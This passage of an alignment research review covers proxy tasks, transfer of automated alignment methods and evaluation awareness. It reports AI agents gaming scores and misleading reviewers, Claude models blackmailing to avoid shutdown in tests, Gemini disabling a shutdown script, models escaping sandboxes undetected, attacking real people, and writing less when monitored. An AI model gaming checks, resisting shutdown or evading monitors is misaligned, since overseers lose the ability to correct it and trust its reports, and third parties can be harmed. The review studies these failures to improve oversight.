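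### The trial on Claude Sonnet 4

Anthropic also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using its production training system and a dataset of preferences between helpful replies. The best version improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

Anthropic's summary says the company tried the agents' most effective method in this trial, but the technical report identifies that method as EM posterior, which had reached 0.78, while the leading method had reached 0.97. The trial is therefore no evidence either way about how the leading method would do on a production model.

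Wen and colleagues trace the failure to the first step. EM posterior can correct a label only if the untrained student clearly prefers one reply, and Claude's underlying model had only weak preferences between the replies in this dataset. The researchers had asked it to choose A or B immediately. They suspect that letting it reason first would have elicited more of its knowledge, and that the failure came from how they ran the trial rather than from the method.

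That may be right, but it is untested. The failure on code had a similar cause, since that method also needed a student that could already judge the answers fairly well. (Wen and colleagues don't name the method that failed on code, so it may or may not have been EM posterior.) A team that wants to move such a method to a new model could first check whether the model meets this requirement, by measuring how often its judgments are right before training. From this quick test, the team would learn whether a full trial was worthwhile.

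The production trial also changed the model, its size, the data and the training system all at once. Success would have shown that the method still worked after all these changes, but the trial failed, and nobody can tell which of them mattered. Testing on small models can also lead researchers to discard methods that would have worked on later models. The agents' ideas that used reinforcement learning mostly failed on the small Qwen models, but Wen and colleagues think some might work on more capable ones.

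### Shortcuts that also carry over

The agents found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. On the mathematics task, one noticed that the most common answer to each question was usually correct, and used that instead of the teacher's labels. On the code task, agents wrote their own tests and ran the programs against them to check directly whether the code worked. They also grouped programs by the AI model that had written them, since some models were right more often than others.

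In another trick, agents extracted correct labels from the scoring system. An agent submitted two sets of predictions that differed on only one example, and the set with the higher PGR had the right label for it. Agents did this for the five examples they were least sure about. They also retrained the same model from many random starting points, kept the luckiest result and used it to train the next model. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries concerned.

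Some of the shortcuts in mathematics and code also worked on the second test sets, which the researchers had made different to expose such shortcuts. If the most common answer is usually right on ordinary problems, it may well be right on competition problems too. But a method that relies on this uses neither the teacher's labels nor the student's knowledge, so researchers learn nothing from its success about how people could supervise a more capable system. Transfer to new data is good evidence only if what carries over belongs to the core of the task. Researchers have to examine how a method works to know whether this is true, and Wen and colleagues could do so fairly easily because the agents' methods were still understandable.

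They therefore kept the search on the chat task, where shortcuts were harder to find, and recommended that others test automated discoveries on datasets not used in the search.

### Ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) applied a similar system to bad behaviour that researchers can already measure. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on one failure at a time for up to 48 hours. They proposed ways to train a small open model, with each training run taking about half an hour on one processor, and saw the trained model's scores on three to five public benchmarks.

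For each benchmark, the score is the share of the gap to perfect behaviour that training closes:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A model that behaves well in 40 per cent of cases before training and 70 per cent afterwards has closed half of the gap to a perfect score. PGR is similar, but its upper limit is what the model could achieve with perfect supervision. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which is zero if any of them shows no improvement, so agents had to improve the behaviour on every benchmark. If a method closes 80 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on the third, the ordinary average is 53 per cent but the geometric mean is 0.

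| Failure | Behaviour | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Saying something the model privately knows is false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helping with a harmful request that someone has disguised | 67% |
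| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group shape the answer | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information where it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Harmful or covert actions to gain an unnecessary advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Making claims that a given source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing | 39% |
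| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

These figures are somewhat too high because, for most failures, each is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. If 150 equally good methods had scores with a typical error of two points, the best score would be about five points too high.

Each failure had a further benchmark that the agents never saw, and the top method did better than no training on all ten of these. The researchers also reapplied the methods to larger models, 1.8 to 4.7 times the size of the originals and sometimes from a different developer, and the improvement remained. They then used Petri, a tool in which an AI plays out invented scenarios with a model over several turns to provoke bad behaviour. The trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every failure and conversation length.

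Petri was the cleanest of these tests because Chen and colleagues did not use Petri scores to choose anything in the main experiments. They had used the unseen benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to test further, and then to measure the larger models. All three comparisons are with an untrained model, though, and a method can do better than that while leaving most of the failure in place.

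Two smaller experiments help explain when benchmark scores carry over. When agents worked on only one benchmark for a given failure, the improvement did not generalise. In other runs, the researchers made agents propose unusual methods, which scored on the benchmarks at least as well as the ordinary ones. Under Petri, the unusual method for power seeking did much better than the ordinary one, but the unusual method for sycophancy did worse. So a variety of benchmarks seems necessary, and even then two methods with similar scores can produce quite different behaviour in conversation.

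Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 alignment researchers, who had up to eight hours each. For all seven failures that these ideas covered, the agents found a better idea. The researchers had one attempt and couldn't see results, so this mostly compared testing one idea with testing 150.

In a separate experiment, agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. That version had received some alignment-related training, but not most of what Anthropic normally uses. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the agents' best dataset, with only about 2,400 examples, closed 65 per cent of the gap on the ten failures, compared with 72 per cent for the released Opus 4.8.

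This result is impressive and involved a production-scale model, but it did not test transfer, because the agents searched directly on the Opus model instead of bringing over a method from small models. They also used Petri audits to guide the search, and the winner's 65 per cent is its score on that audit, so Petri was no longer an independent check in this experiment. Chen and colleagues still show a method carrying over only to models up to 4.7 times larger.

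Agents cheated here too. A monitor read the records of all 1,601 attempts and found cheating in 39 (2.4 per cent), and the researchers excluded those attempts. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a higher score by chance. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, the agent copied the format of a benchmark into its training data, and in eight, it tried to mislead the program that reviewed its proposals. Some attempts involved more than one kind of cheating. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to mention such plans in its written reasoning, but warns that future models might not.

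The paper lists several limitations that matter for the target problem. Benchmarks and audits are only proxies for what happens in real use. The researchers checked for lost abilities only in mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions, so a method may have damaged others. Some failures are too rare or too new to have benchmarks. The researchers also did not test whether the improvements would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which commercial models undergo.

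### Training on the test

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) began with a failure in a model that people were already using, whereas the experiments described above began with a score and tested whether improvements in it held elsewhere. In fictional test scenarios, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Other scenarios gave a model the chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Averaged over the three, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22 per cent of the time.

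The team first tried the obvious remedy, which was to generate thousands of similar scenarios and train the model on the responses in which Claude did not misbehave. This helped surprisingly little. It worked much better when the responses also explained Claude's ethical reasons for refusing. The team then tried quite different data, in which the user, rather than the AI, faces a dilemma and asks for advice.

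| Training data | Size in tokens (word pieces) | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, Claude refuses | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, Claude refuses and gives ethical reasons | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users with difficult dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Models trained on the last two datasets did about equally well on the original tests but differed on a separate set of automated audits covering many other kinds of misbehaviour. The model trained on advice had the best overall score on these audits, whereas Kutasov and colleagues report that training on cases like the test did not reduce misalignment on audits of this kind.

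Something similar happened in released models. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like the tests, and the model's rate of blackmail fell nearly to zero. In situations far from that training, however, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on such scenarios. The two models differed in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it removes little of the misalignment and makes what remains harder to detect.

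Using training data unlike the test was not enough to make training work. The team produced the advice data in several steps. In the last step, Claude rewrote each reply to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without this rewriting, the model still misbehaved 19 per cent of the time. Most of the improvement came from the quality of the replies, and perhaps of their reasoning.

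Kutasov and colleagues got further evidence by training a model on documents instead of conversations. The documents were discussions of the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, and few had anything to do with the test scenarios, but the rate of blackmail still fell from 65 to 19 per cent. Adding descriptions of unused tools to ordinary safety training also helped. This fits their view that Claude failed when acting on its own with tools because its earlier safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations.

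These results are compatible with those of Chen and colleagues, whose agents pursued benchmark scores and still produced improvements that held up in audits. Those agents had to improve several different benchmarks at once, and a monitor rejected training data that imitated the benchmarks. When they worked on one benchmark, the gain did not generalise, which is what Kutasov and colleagues found with their single family of scenarios. Both studies suggest that a model trained on a narrow set of cases may learn only how to handle those cases. The studies point to different remedies, a variety of benchmarks and an explanation of principles, which nobody has compared on the same model.

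### Whether later training undoes the change

Companies usually follow alignment training with much more training, to make a model better at reasoning and other work. Kutasov and colleagues tested whether the effects of alignment training survive one kind of further training, reinforcement learning on tasks about avoiding harm. Among several versions of a small Claude model, those trained on text about the constitution kept their advantage. This was a fairly easy test to pass, because the further training also rewarded good behaviour.

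The results in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* are less encouraging. OpenAI researchers trained a model on documents about misaligned AI during midtraining, the stage between a model's original training on large amounts of text and its later training as an assistant. The model became less aligned in situations close to those documents, but the effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. The effect also did not extend to more realistic tests of conversation and independent work, where it made little difference whether the documents described aligned or misaligned AI.

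The documents, the models and the later training all differed between the two companies, so each finding could be correct for its own case. Anthropic has used its techniques in every production model since Opus 4.5 and seen improvements, which suggests that some of the effect survives full training. But it changed other parts of the safety training at the same time. A clearer test would be to train only one of two copies of a model on the constitutional documents, then give both the same long training in mathematics and coding.

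Earlier training can also change the effect of later alignment training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents describing different intended values, then gave both the same alignment training. The models could end up with different values. A team that gets good results from a set of training examples therefore can't assume the same examples will have the same effect on a model with different earlier training.

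Experience at Anthropic seems to be mixed. Writing for a team that studies Claude's inner workings, Lindsey (2026) says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues had reported their successes seven months earlier. Both accounts can be true if a few carefully made datasets generalise well and most do not, but it would be a mistake to treat the successes as typical.

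### Steps towards the target problem that nobody has tested

Measuring PGR requires correct answers. Burns and colleagues needed them to calculate the ceiling, and the agents in the later study received scores based on them throughout their search. If people supervise a system on work they can't judge, they won't be able to calculate its PGR. They could still use a method discovered earlier on tasks with known answers, but they couldn't check whether it worked. Anthropic hopes to move toward such work gradually by using good weak-to-strong methods to train models that can evaluate less clear-cut tasks. That plan relies on the same kind of transfer that succeeded only partly between chat and code.

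None of these studies tested its methods on a model known to be working against them. The Qwen student had no reason to hide what it knew from its teacher. A deceptively aligned student could score well even if the training method had failed.

The results are also averages over many cases, so they are weak evidence of reliability in high-stakes situations. Claude Opus 4.5 never misbehaved in the blackmail tests or related ones, but Kutasov and colleagues say this does not guarantee good behavior in other situations. A PGR of 0.97 gives even less assurance, because the ceiling model itself makes mistakes.

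There has been one unplanned test of whether audit results carry over to real situations. During cybersecurity exercises in 2026, Claude models broke into real computer systems that they had been told were simulated. After investigating, Anthropic concluded that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. The best evidence of transfer in both *Teaching Claude Why* and the study of ten failures came from similar audits. If a model can recognise an audit, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 could recognise tests, even a large improvement in audit results might disappear in real use.

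## Assessing whether a proxy task measures the right thing

A gain can carry over from one test to another even if neither measures what researchers care about. Researchers therefore also have to assess proxy validity, the degree to which success on a proxy task is evidence of progress on the target problem.

Google DeepMind considers a proxy task good if success on it would make researchers believe they were closer to their real goal. Probability theory gives a way to calculate how much that belief should change.

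### How much a pass should change a belief

Suppose researchers give a new method a 20 per cent chance of working on the target problem, and suppose 90 per cent of methods that would work there also pass the proxy task. These numbers are invented, and they aren't yet enough to interpret a pass. The researchers also need to know how often useless methods pass. Bayes' rule combines the three numbers:

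P(works | pass) = P(works) × P(pass | works) / P(pass)

If 60 per cent of useless methods pass, the chance that a method both works and passes is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, and the chance that it is useless and passes is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. A pass then raises the probability that a method works from 20 per cent to only 0.18 / 0.66, or 27 per cent. If 10 per cent of useless methods pass, a pass raises it to 0.18 / 0.26, or 69 per cent.

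How strongly a pass suggests that a method works depends on the likelihood ratio, P(pass | works) / P(pass | useless), which is 1.5 in one case and 9 in the other. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 4 by this ratio gives the odds that the method works after a pass.

| Useless methods that pass | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Belief after a pass | Belief after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | 27% | 6% |
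| 10% | 9 | 69% | 3% |

Researchers who defend a proxy task often explain why a good method should succeed on it. They are justifying the 90 per cent figure, which is the same in both rows. The case for the task depends at least as much on why a bad method would fail.

An easy task can still help rule methods out. Even in the first row, a failure lowers the belief that a method is good from 20 to 6 per cent. But this works only if good methods rarely fail. If mistakes in execution made half of the good methods fail, a failure on the stricter task would lower that belief only to 12 per cent. Redwood Research was in roughly this position with its injury classifier.

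A pass is also less informative when a team has searched over many methods. If each useless method has a 10 per cent chance of passing and the team independently tries 20 of them, the chance that at least one passes is 88 per cent. This is one way proxy tasks are subject to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it. DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that only catches explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie now. The detector could do extremely well on a benchmark full of admissions but miss a model that deceives strategically.

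Researchers can estimate how often useless methods pass a proxy task by testing some they know to be useless, but they can't do the same for good methods, because nobody knows of a method that works on the target problem.

### Face, construct and predictive validity

Psychologists who design tests distinguish several kinds of validity. A test has face validity if it seems to a reasonable person to measure the right thing. It has construct validity if its score reflects the property it is meant to measure rather than some other property. It has predictive validity if its score forecasts a later outcome, as when high scorers on an entrance exam go on to do better in their courses.

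A test of whether AI models resist being switched off shows how a task can have the first kind without the second. A model solves a set of mathematics problems on a computer, fetching each one with a command. It learns that fetching the next problem will cause it to be shut down before it has finished the set, but it can disable the shutdown script. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes did this, even after being explicitly asked to allow the shutdown.

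Google DeepMind's interpretability team read Gemini's written reasoning and found that it resisted shutdown because it was confused, although the behavior looked like self-preservation. Gemini couldn't both finish the problems it had been given and allow the shutdown. When the team added to the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, Gemini always complied, so its score measured how it settles a conflict between two instructions. Confusion may not explain every case, since the research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted after the same clarification.

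Makers of AI benchmarks often neglect construct validity. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Many benchmarks were meant to measure properties with vague or disputed definitions, such as reasoning or harmlessness, and many used questions from convenient sources. Only about 16 per cent used statistical tests when comparing models. Bean and colleagues recommend that designers define the property first, separate it from other abilities that the questions require, and investigate what caused the errors. DeepMind's shutdown investigation is an example of the last step.

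*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen et al., 2025) defines validity by whether the evidence supports a particular claim, so the same benchmark can be valid for one claim and invalid for another. The shutdown test is good evidence that Gemini may disable a shutdown script when its instructions conflict. That should matter to an engineer who plans to give the model ordinary work, even though the result is poor evidence that the model wants to survive.

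### What medicine learned about stand-in measures

Medical researchers have studied this problem for decades. Finding out whether a drug prevents deaths can take years, so many trials instead use a surrogate endpoint, such as blood pressure, which can be measured sooner and stands in for the outcome patients care about.

In *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989), the biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion for when this is legitimate. Let Z be the treatment, S the surrogate and T the true outcome. The surrogate has to predict the true outcome, and it has to capture the treatment's whole effect on that outcome:

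P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

For a blood-pressure drug, this means that once doctors know a patient's blood pressure, learning whether the patient took the drug should not change their estimate of stroke risk. If it does, the drug affects strokes in some way that doesn't show up in blood pressure.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial showed the danger of relying on a proxy. Heart attack survivors are more likely to die suddenly if their hearts often produce extra beats, and by the 1980s doctors were widely prescribing drugs to suppress these beats. The researchers confirmed that a drug suppressed each patient's extra beats before randomly assigning the patient to the drug or a placebo. Echt and colleagues reported in 1991 that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo.

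The drugs had passed the surrogate test by reducing extra heartbeats in every patient, but the death rate more than doubled. Extra beats did predict death in untreated patients, so the surrogate had some predictive validity. But the drugs could also provoke fatal rhythms, and counting extra beats did not detect that risk.

For a proxy task, Z would be the method used to make a model safe, S the proxy score, and T whether the model later causes a catastrophe. Prentice's criterion then requires that models with the same score are equally safe, whichever method was used. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 are a possible counterexample. Both had blackmail rates at or near zero, but Sonnet, which was trained on scenarios similar to the blackmail test, misbehaved much more often than Opus elsewhere.

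### Why alignment researchers lack outcome data

To check a surrogate, medical researchers collect trials that measured both the surrogate and the true outcome, and see whether treatments that improved one also improved the other. Alignment researchers can't do this for the target problem. No AI system has yet caused the kind of catastrophe they want to prevent, so the true outcome has never varied, and they can't run a trial that lets some models cause such a catastrophe.

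Even if alignment researchers had data linking results on a proxy task to results on the future control problem, the data might not stay useful for long. Statins lower a form of cholesterol and prevent deaths, but another drug, torcetrapib, lowered the same cholesterol and deaths rose by more than half in a trial of about 15,000 patients. A surrogate measure that doctors have validated for one kind of drug may mislead them about another. Alignment researchers face new training methods and new models every few months, and either could break a link between proxy and outcome that held before.

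Researchers can collect outcomes for minor, common misbehaviour. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes taking conversations from real use, removing identifying details and having a new model continue them from the same point. If the task involves tools, another model imitates the tools' responses. OpenAI can then forecast how often the new model will misbehave and compare the forecast with what happens after release.

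*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports how accurate such forecasts were for kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation came closer to the true rate than the previous model's rate did in 8 of 11 comparisons, and it came closer in all 4 comparisons with a set of deliberately challenging prompts. This is some evidence of predictive validity, but not much, because a method no better than using the previous model's rate would come closer in at least 8 of 11 comparisons about 11 per cent of the time.

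Such forecasts are possible because the misbehaviour happens often enough to count soon after release. A failure that happens once in a hundred million conversations wouldn't appear in the simulation, and researchers would have no outcome to compare with the forecast until it was too late. For these rare failures, they have to look for specific reasons the proxy might not measure the right thing.

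### A metric with no clear link to the goal

The DeepMind team could not tell how much its improved scores for sparse autoencoders mattered, partly because of how those scores work. A network represents its input at each stage as a long list of numbers, called activations. A sparse autoencoder rewrites this list as a combination of a few components from a very large dictionary, then reconstructs the original numbers from them. Designers judge each new version by how well it balances using few components against losing little information.

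Researchers can measure the loss of information by putting the reconstruction back into the network and seeing how much worse the network predicts text. Suppose the network's prediction error is normally 2.0, rises to 7.0 if researchers delete the activations, and is 2.1 with the reconstruction. The autoencoder has then recovered (7.0 − 2.1) / (7.0 − 2.0), or 98 per cent, of the performance lost by deleting the activations.

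A score of 98 per cent is hard to interpret. A perfect score would mean that the autoencoder had lost nothing that matters for prediction, but Google DeepMind considers this highly unrealistic. Larger autoencoders capture concepts that smaller ones had left in the error, so the error contains meaningful information. If a model's plan to deceive its users were in the missing 2 per cent, an autoencoder that recovered 99 per cent might still miss it. Researchers had no idea how much more likely a useful autoencoder was to score well than a useless one.

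The team learned more from tasks defined independently of sparse autoencoders, such as testing the detector on unfamiliar data, where it mostly did no better. Results were similarly poor when researchers used the autoencoders' components to make a model forget things. Nguyen and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders seemed better for detecting personal information, but did worse than other methods on purely English data. The components did help researchers make unexpected discoveries, such as a model's internal record of which people and places it can recall facts about.

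Anthropic made another comparison in its work on evaluation awareness in Sonnet 4.5. Sparse autoencoders did no better than a direction computed from a single pair of prompts, even though they should have been good at finding a clean representation of an abstract idea such as "this is a test". The DeepMind team decided to give sparse autoencoders lower priority, and doubts it could have decided this with any confidence from reconstruction scores.

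Researchers can check whether a proxy task measures the right thing by predicting, before they collect results, an outcome that can be described without the technique's own concepts, and by comparing the technique with the simplest alternative. For example, finding that changing a component makes a model blackmail people more often is stronger evidence than finding that the component "represents" evaluation awareness.

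But a downstream task can have its own shortcuts. In the experiment where researchers searched a model for a hidden goal, they also received a dataset containing the documents that had instilled it. These documents were a small fraction of the dataset, but they were obviously suspicious. Some researchers therefore found the goal essentially through a clever text search, which DeepMind doubts would work on a real system. A team could repeat the experiment without the documents to find out how much they mattered.

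### Scores that follow general capability

A safety score can also rise just because models are becoming more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) statistically combined dozens of language models' scores on ordinary benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score per model, then measured how closely scores on safety benchmarks correlated with it. Many correlated closely, including widely used benchmarks of truthfulness and ethical knowledge, but others, such as measures of resistance to jailbreaks, did not. The paper uses "safetywashing" to mean presenting gains in capability as progress in safety.

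A team that wants calibrated models but tracks the Brier score could report steady progress while its models only learned more facts. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, it is right 70 per cent of the time when it gives 70 per cent confidence. The Brier score, for which lower is better, averages the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Suppose one model is right 90 per cent of the time and always gives 90 per cent confidence, while another is right 60 per cent of the time and always gives 60 per cent. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0.09 and the second 0.24. A measure that compares stated confidence with accuracy would give both models the same perfect score.

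To check whether a safety score merely reflects general capability, researchers can compare models of equal capability. To test a method, they can train two copies of one model, one with the method and one without, and check that the method improves the safety score more than the capability scores. They can also use ordinary capability training as a placebo. If extra training in mathematics raises a supposed honesty score as much as honesty training does, a higher score is poor evidence that the honesty training works.

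A safety problem can be important even if performance on it correlates with general capability. For example, a model that can recognise dangerous chemicals is safer in a laboratory than one that can't. Ren and colleagues' argument is mainly about where safety researchers should spend their effort. A low correlation also doesn't show that a benchmark is valid, since a benchmark that scored models at random would have no correlation with capability.

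Capability can also make safety scores worse. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests new models for the government, tracks monitorability, the extent to which a monitor can catch a system doing something undesirable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. For instance, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. For earlier models, the limit was about 6 minutes.

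One of AISI's results also shows how the same data can measure capability or behaviour. In the most weakly protected of its simulated sandboxes, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45 per cent of the attempts it carried out, compared with under 15 per cent for earlier models. That figure excludes refusals, which made up 64 per cent of all the model's runs. If refusals were equally common in this sandbox, the model escaped undetected in about 16 per cent of runs there. The 45 per cent estimates what the model can do if it tries, which matters if a later version might refuse less, while the 16 per cent is closer to an estimate of what it does. Training the model to refuse more often would reduce the 16 per cent without reducing the 45 per cent.

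### Models that recognise the test

Evaluation awareness threatens almost any test of behaviour, because a capable model may recognise the test and act as the testers seem to want. In the best-known case, Sonnet 4.5 scored 0 per cent on Anthropic's alignment tests, but roughly 8 per cent after researchers suppressed its evaluation awareness. However, the suppression method also needs validating.

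The intervention, called steering, subtracts a multiple of v, the direction that corresponds to suspecting a test, from the model's activations h:

h′ = h − αv

Subtracting v is supposed to reveal how Sonnet behaves when it thinks a situation is real. But Google DeepMind raises the possibility that v contains more than suspicion and overlaps with concepts related to misalignment, so that subtracting it caused bad behaviour Sonnet would never have shown in a real situation. The team doesn't think this happened, but considers it an important alternative to rule out. It also asks whether Sonnet had recognised a test or only a fictional scenario, which would have different implications for real use.

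DeepMind also observed that several steering vectors completely stopped Sonnet from mentioning that it might be in a test but did not lead to blackmail, which makes the 8 per cent harder to interpret. These vectors may have removed only the talk of tests and left the recognition in place, or the vectors that did produce blackmail may have worked partly through some effect other than suppressing awareness. A team that tried many vectors and reported the one with the most misbehaviour would probably find some whether or not the model had been hiding anything. DeepMind therefore says that researchers should choose a vector only by how well it suppresses awareness, not by its rate of misbehaviour.

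Researchers can also subtract random directions of the same size as v, to see how much misbehaviour comes from disturbing the network at all. They can apply v in situations that the model already takes to be real, where removing suspicion should change little. If misbehaviour rises there as well, v is probably doing something else. Instead of steering the model, they can also make the scenario more realistic. The two methods have different side effects, so it would be reassuring if both produced about the same rate of misbehaviour.

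Evaluation awareness is now common enough that researchers can't treat it as an occasional nuisance. 凤凰网 reports that in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of runs whether it was being evaluated. Anthropic used a narrower measure in its own audits, examining the model's internal activity and having a judging model score how strongly the evidence linked awareness of a test to something Mythos 5.2 did. The link was strong enough to count in 43 per cent of transcripts, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5.

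These figures are compatible, since a model can wonder whether it is being tested without acting on the thought. But neither measures how much worse the model would behave if it suspected nothing. The forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) makes this criticism of Anthropic's published assessment, which gives little or no estimate of the effect's size or even its direction. Developers want evaluation invariance, meaning that a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested. Tests of a fully invariant model would be valid even if it recognised every one.

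### What the model thinks the test is for

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models' behaviour on a test of whether an agent respects warnings with their behaviour in similar situations during real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. All six behaved worse in the test, although people naturally assume that models behave better when they know they are being tested.

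The gaps ranged from 10 to 37 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). In 57 to 84 per cent of test cases, depending on the model, the models wrote in their reasoning that they were being evaluated, compared with 5 to 24 per cent in real use. When a model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61 per cent of the time. When it guessed instead that the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in its environment, in which case ignoring a warning would be sensible, it succeeded only 23 per cent of the time.

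A model that correctly guesses the objective of a test may also differ in other ways, such as reading more carefully. Hsu and Arnesen therefore ran an experiment in which they varied what they told the models about the test. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Naming the correct objective improved its performance substantially, and naming a wrong one reduced it. This is good evidence that what a model believes the objective to be affects its behaviour, though the experiment covered only one test and six models from one company, and the test cases were only approximately matched to real ones.

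*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an experiment that gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a honeypot, a task with a tempting opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 per cent of runs without it and 53 per cent with it. The result fits Hsu and Arnesen's explanation, despite an apparent conflict, because the line also gave a strong hint about what the benchmark measured. The author did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

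Evaluation awareness can raise or lower a score, so researchers can't correct for it by assuming that the real rate of misbehaviour is higher than the measured one. A biased test can still rank models correctly. OpenAI reports that models that did better on the warnings test also tended to do better in real use, and concludes that the test was still useful for comparing them. With only six models, though, general capability might explain part of this, since a more capable model may be better at noticing and understanding warnings in both settings.

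A model's awareness that it may be in a test also gives people a reason to dismiss bad results. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task, through software they might install. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of misalignment even if the model reasons that nothing is real.

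This advice is compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's finding. A model that ignores warnings in a test may do so less often in real use, so the test is a poor guide to how often this will happen. The test result is still evidence that the model will ignore a warning if it comes to believe something that seems to justify doing so, and a capable model working alone may come to believe many things. Good behaviour in a test the model has recognised is much weaker evidence, because a model with bad aims would also have a reason to behave well there.

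### Noticing when a proxy has stopped tracking its goal

A proxy task that was valid for one generation of models may not be valid for the next. Google DeepMind tells researchers to keep asking how their proxy could diverge from what they care about, test it on different data, and change or replace it when it no longer tracks the goal. A reviewer objected in 2026 that this leaves out the hardest part, which is how anyone would notice that the proxy had stopped tracking the goal. The advice doesn't specify who should check the proxy, when they should check it, or what result should make a team abandon it.

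In the Sonnet 4.5 case, the rate of misbehaviour unexpectedly fell to zero, and the model often wrote that it suspected a test. This suggests that an unexplained improvement is a reason to check the measure before believing the result.

Teams can also check whether two measures of the same property have begun to diverge. On peralice's set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 per cent of the time, while Opus 5.5 had the next lowest rate, at about 30 per cent. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task whose scoring had accidental flaws, and overall it seemed to overclaim and exploit weak scoring about as often as Opus 5.5. If further work confirms this, honeypots no longer measured honesty for that model, and anyone who ran only honeypots would have mistaken its lower cheating rate for a large improvement in honesty.

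OpenAI does something similar on a larger scale. It has started to track the gap between its tests and real use. It also gives AI auditors a lot of computing power to search for misbehaviour that its fixed tests miss. These audits have caught models using other people's credentials to finish a task and fabricating records to replace lost data. When an audit exposes a gap, OpenAI builds a new test to cover it. This is a better answer than DeepMind's advice to the question of who does the checking, though OpenAI is still auditing its own models.

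Teams could decide in advance what result should count against a proxy. They might run a few methods they know to be useless through the task with every new generation of models, and stop relying on the task once more than a third of them pass. At that pass rate, even if 90 per cent of good methods passed, a good method would be less than three times as likely to pass as a useless one. A pass would then raise a 20 per cent belief that a method works to about 40 per cent at most.

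Some of the warning signs may not last. Researchers noticed much of the evaluation awareness described here because models wrote about it. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI has found that its agents write noticeably less reasoning once they learn that a monitor is watching. Models can also do more of their thinking without writing it down. If the next model never mentions a test, it may have stopped noticing tests or only stopped writing about them. Researchers will need to examine its internal activity, or its behaviour in real use, to tell which.

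## Whether any present task resembles the decisive case

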